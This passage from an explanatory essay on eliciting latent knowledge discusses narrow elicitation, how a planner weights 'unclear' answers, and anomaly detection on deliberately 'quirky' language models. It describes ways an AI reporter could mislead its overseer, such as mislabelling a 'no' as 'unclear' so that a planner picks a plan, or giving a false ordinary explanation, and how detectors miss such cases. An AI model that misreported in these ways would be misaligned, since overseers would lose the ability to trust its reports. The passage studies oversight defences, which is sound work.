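It might be enough for an overseer to get honest answers to clear questions and to reject any plan that would make an important question unclear. The overseer may then not need a system that can talk sensibly about phlogiston or the rebuilt diamond.

Christiano and colleagues take roughly this view. They aim for *narrow elicitation*, which means seeking answers only to questions that already mean something to the human and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew the facts. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts, and important things may happen that people have no way of asking about. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that solving this narrow problem would be enough to make powerful AI systems safe to use, and they would start with it even if it weren't.

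They compare a good future to the diamond in the vault. An AI system that keeps people safe and gives them time to grow wiser doesn't have to know what they ultimately want, because they can work that out later. With its assumptions written out, the argument might go like this:

1. For now, an AI system only has to keep people safe and their options open.
2. In a future that is going well, it is clear whether people are alive, healthy and happy.
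3. A planner, the part of the system that searches for actions, can recognise and reject plans that would make this unclear.
4. Enough good plans remain.

If all this is true, the reporter never has to get an unclear question right.

Christiano and colleagues also sketch how people could put off the hard questions. Suppose the system can lock somebody's door tonight or leave it unlocked. The person asks the reporter about the version of themselves that would exist tomorrow in each case, perhaps learns that one would miss a meal, and chooses which one to trust with later decisions. That version chooses a successor the same way, and so on. After many steps, the latest successor may understand enough to judge the far future, and the system acts on its prediction of that judgement. Small errors could add up along the way, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people living ordinary lives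 run the same risk.

### Unclear but harmless, clear but harmful

Christiano and colleagues think that once it is ambiguous whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong. This is a sensible default, but it has exceptions. To repair the body's main artery, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to around 20°C and stop blood flow for about half an hour. The patient has no heartbeat, no breath and almost no detectable brain activity, but most such patients recover.

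A doctor from 1850 would have had no good answer to whether this patient was alive, because he or she would never have heard of anyone recovering from such a state. If that doctor were the overseer, a planner that avoided every unclear answer would never allow the operation.

Things can also go wrong while every clear question gets a reassuring answer. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would let the reporter attribute this to randomness, since people have no better explanation of why anybody says "7". If Alice asks for the capital of France and the machines make Bob say "Paris", the reporter must not say that he learned it at school, because that usual explanation is false here. Narrow elicitation would therefore miss machines that interfered only with choices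 that already look random.

In another of their examples, somebody watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designed to increase the number of paperclips in the world. Five years later, this person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The person never goes hungry or gets hurt, and no question they would think to ask reveals the manipulation.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect the reporter to detect this. They would instead compare many futures that looked equally good beforehand. If the person could just as happily have watched any of a thousand advertisements, and only this one leads to paperclips, 999 of the possible later selves will think a life of making paperclips turned out badly. The system should give their opinion more weight than the single enthusiast's.

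They also describe a problem with this remedy. People might reason well only in ordinary air, and slowly lose their minds in most other mixtures of gases. Averaging over many mixtures would then favour the conclusions of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would add a presumption in favour of conditions like those humans are adapted to. Somebody still has to decide which new conditions are similar enough, and the old examples may not settle that.

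### Finding the edge of the clear cases

The iteration argument claimed that a safe reporter could keep extending its answers to every case. One reply was that a concept need not cover every case. The reporter would recognise the easy cases, solve some hard ones that have clear answers, and label the rest "ambiguous". The planner would then look for plans that get a clear "yes". It could make sure that nobody was burning in a volcano even if it had no rule for which collections of molecules count as a person.

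Narrow elicitation doesn't guarantee enough for oversight. Christiano and colleagues count a reporter as successful if it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. For the rebuilt diamond, "yes" isn't unambiguously worse than "no". A reporter could therefore answer "yes" in every unclear case and still succeed by this standard, and each "yes" would let the planner go ahead.

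The obvious fix is to let the reporter answer "unclear" and train it to treat "yes" as worse than "unclear" when a question has no settled answer. People would have to label such cases and would disagree about some of them. If a diamond has lost almost enough atoms for sensible speakers to doubt that it is the same diamond, it may be unclear whether "unclear" is the right answer. The planner can treat doubtful cases as unclear, which loses little if it has other plans that leave the diamond alone.

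Mistakes are more serious, because a planner searches through many plans and so tends to find the ones the reporter gets wrong. Suppose it considers a million plans. A thousand keep the diamond safe in ordinary ways, 100,000 leave it in an unclear condition, and the rest fail. The reporter judges all the ordinary plans and failures correctly, but wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of the unclear plans. Then 2,000 plans get a "yes", and half of those answers are wrong.

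The planner might do worse than half if it chose the cheapest of the 2,000. For instance, taking the diamond apart every evening and rebuilding it every morning could save a lot of money on night guards.

An overseer could require a "yes" to the original question and to two near questions, such as whether the stone's original atoms are there and whether it has stayed in one piece. If the reporter had a 1% error rate on each of just two questions, and the errors were independent, only about 10 of the unclear plans would pass both. The errors would probably not be independent, since a plan that causes a wrong answer to one question may well cause a wrong answer to the other.

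### The price of refusing unfamiliar plans

A planner could instead avoid plans that work in unfamiliar ways. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Paul Christiano (2022) suggests starting with cases where nobody has tampered with the sensors and the model predicts that the diamond will appear to stay in the vault. Researchers would look inside the model for the explanation of those predictions. When the model predicts that the diamond will also appear on camera under a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation applies.

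An explanation of the predictions in ordinary cases probably wouldn't account for the prediction in the slow theft, so the check could raise an alarm without anybody deciding whether the diamond had survived. But an explanation may be so broad that it also accounts for the predictions in a new case where the diamond isn't safe.

A commenter called Vaniver objected to Christiano's proposal, arguing that the typical important case involves doing something for unusual reasons, such as developing a safe cure for cancer. A new cure may make patients well by a process that no earlier patient went through. An alarm would then be correct, because the explanation is new, but the cure might still be excellent.

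How much harm it does to refuse a plan depends on what happens without it. In the vault, the planner can leave the diamond where it is and lose nothing, but if it refuses to try a new cancer drug, some patients will die of cancer. So the claim that enough good plans remain is much easier to believe when the task is to guard something than when it is to invent something.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a version of this premise, namely that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI system carries out complicated plans to gain influence on their behalf. They also want cautious people to remain competitive, and those people would fall behind if caution meant giving up most new technology.

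An overseer can make refusals cheaper by treating an alarm as a reason to investigate instead of a reason to reject the plan. But this works only if the alarms are reasonably accurate, and so far they aren't accurate enough. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes tests on language models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave normally in some situations and abnormally in others. The detectors learned from easy, correctly labelled examples and then tried to flag cases in which the model's internal activity looked different. They did well on some tasks, but no detector worked across all the models and tasks. (In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center explains their growing scepticism about the center's wider research plans.)

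### Three plans

Almost any plan has some chance of ending in an unclear situation, so a planner that rejected every such chance would have nothing left. It needs a way to compare them. Suppose the overseer asks whether the diamond will still be in the vault on Friday, and the system has three plans:

| Plan | Chance of "yes" | Chance of "no" | Chance of "unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
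| B | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

"Unclear" here means that the question has no settled answer for the condition the diamond ends up in, not that the prediction is uncertain.

A planner that counts "unclear" as "no" adds the last two columns. The chance of a bad result is then 0.10 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.15 for C, so it chooses A, the plan with the smallest chance of an unclear result. A planner that tries only to avoid a "no" ignores the last column and chooses B, which has the largest chance of an unclear result, although this rule also sounds cautious.

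Each rule gives an extreme weight to "unclear". Let a "no" cost 1, a "yes" cost 0 and an unclear result cost *u*, somewhere between 0 and 1. The expected cost of a plan is then

*P*(no) + *u* × *P*(unclear)

This comes to 0.08 + 0.02*u* for A, 0.01 + 0.29*u* for B and 0.05 + 0.10*u* for C. B has the lowest total if *u* is below about 0.21, C if *u* is between about 0.21 and 0.375, and A if *u* is above 0.375. Neither of the two simple rules would ever choose C, even though it is best in the middle range.

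The right value of *u* depends on what the overseer wants and on what has made the answer unclear. A workshop that uses the diamond to cut glass loses nothing if somebody rebuilds it, so *u* is 0 and B is the best plan. An heir who wants the stone to have an unbroken history would count the rebuilding as a loss, which makes *u* 1 and favours A. But if the unclear results under all three plans came from someone gradually replacing the atoms, the history would be unbroken, and the heir might prefer B. The label "unclear" covers both cases, so the overseer should ask what the unclear outcomes consist of before choosing a weight.

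The weight given to "unclear" also affects how much a reporter could gain by mislabelling a plain "no" as "unclear". If it relabelled all of plan A's "no" results, A's chances would appear to be 0.90 for "yes", 0 for "no" and 0.10 for "unclear". A planner that tried only to avoid a "no" would switch from B to A. A planner that counted "unclear" as "no" would still assign A a 0.10 chance of a bad result, so the false label would make no difference.

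### How the strawberry got there

Sometimes the overseer can avoid the unclear question by asking a different one. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people have asked an AI system to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. The question "Is that really a strawberry?" may have no clear answer, since people have never had to decide exactly which arrangements of atoms count. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking why the object has the features of a strawberry, and then asking the same thing about its cause. An ordinary strawberry has a history like this:

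1. Somebody picked it from a strawberry plant.
2. That plant grew from a seed of another strawberry plant.
3. The earlier plant had a similar origin, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI system did anything strange.

The history departs from the ordinary one at the first step if the system assembled the fruit directly, and at the second if it assembled a plant with the right DNA and picked the fruit from that. The reporter might be able to say only that the atoms came together by chance, or that the cause is beyond the overseer's understanding. But the overseer would still learn that the history wasn't ordinary, without having to decide what counts as a strawberry.

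Christiano and colleagues care most about applying this to people. If a camera shows somebody who looks safe and happy, the ordinary explanation is that the person really is and the camera works. But the camera could be pointing at a video, or the person could be an actor trained to look happy. Like the carefully chosen replacement chair, these scenes look normal only because somebody has worked to make them look that way. The reporter doesn't have to describe the trick, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation when that explanation is false.

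Ordinary histories can be less tidy than the example suggests. Commercial growers usually raise strawberry plants from runners, stems that spread along the ground and take root, so an overseer who insisted on seeds would reject most of the strawberries in the shops. The overseer could add runners to the list of ordinary origins, and then perhaps plants grown from a few cells in a laboratory, but at some point sensible people would disagree about whether an origin was still ordinary. The question about causes has borderline cases too, but they are different ones, and the object on the plate may be a clear case.

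### What the answer is for

Tracing the causes would not help someone who asked for an artificial strawberry and wants to know whether to eat it, because they already know that its history is unusual. In *Disguised Queries*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends considering what the person wants the answer for.

He imagines a factory that sorts blue, egg-shaped objects called bleggs from red cubes called rubes. About 98% of bleggs contain vanadium, a useful metal, and the other 2% contain palladium, as rubes do. Almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, whichever metal they contain, and almost no rubes do.

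Suppose a worker finds an ordinary-looking blegg with palladium inside. Somebody who wants to collect the palladium should put it in the rube bin, while somebody who wants to guess whether it will glow should treat it as a blegg. Yudkowsky thinks it is pointless to keep asking which it really is once both people have what they need. The question "Is this object a blegg?" can stand in for different questions on different occasions, and he claims that nobody would have a reason to care about it if it stood in for none.

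The two methods can give different answers about the diamond. The table compares the original question with one about causes and one about purpose, for an overseer who wants to cut glass.

| What happens | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Does the stone look the same because nobody has touched it? | Will the stone in the vault cut glass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
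| A guard dusts it and puts it back | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |
| Someone replaces it atom by atom | Unclear | "No" | "Yes" |
| Someone takes it apart and rebuilds it | Unclear | "No" | "Yes" |
| A thief swaps it for another diamond | "No" | "No" | "Yes" |
| A thief leaves a plastic copy | "No" | "No" | "No" |

Both replacement questions have clear answers in every row, but where the original question has a settled answer, the answer to each replacement sometimes differs from it. An overseer who asked only about causes would reject a plan because of a duster, and one who asked only about cutting glass would accept a theft if the thief left a good diamond behind. The reporter should therefore answer a replacement question in addition to the original.

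### When the new question is no better

A replacement question helps only if it has the same answer under every acceptable description of the situation. The owner of the mirror-imaged dog might naturally replace "Is the dog healthy?" with "Is its body working normally?", but that is no clearer when the dog has perfect organs but is going to starve. "Will it be alive in a month?" works better, because people can answer it without deciding what counts as normal.

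Tracing causes gets harder as time passes, because the overseer has to trace back to something that existed before the system did anything strange. If AI systems have been redesigning crops for fifty years, the last undisputed strawberry plant may be hundreds of generations back. The overseer would have to judge which of the changes since then were ordinary.

Asking about purpose can also lead back to the original question, because people sometimes care about a thing itself and not only about what they can do with it. If the reporter asks the heir why it matters whether the diamond is the same one, the heir may say that it has to be the stone their grandmother wore. After somebody has rebuilt the diamond, "Is this the stone she wore?" is just as unclear as "Is this the same diamond?" Yudkowsky could reply that the heir really wants something else, such as a reminder of her, but the heir may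 already have considered an exact copy and rejected it.

Staying alive is the most serious example. Suppose a doctor offers to replace a patient's failing neurons one by one with tiny computers that do the same work. The patient asks, "Will I survive?" The patient may have no further purpose in asking, and describing the causes would only repeat what the doctor has said. A cautious planner could reasonably reject the procedure for a healthy person and leave the decision for later. But if the patient will certainly die within a month without it, the answer if they wait is clearly "no". A planner that counted "unclear" as "no" would then rate the operation and certain death as equally bad, and many patients would disagree.
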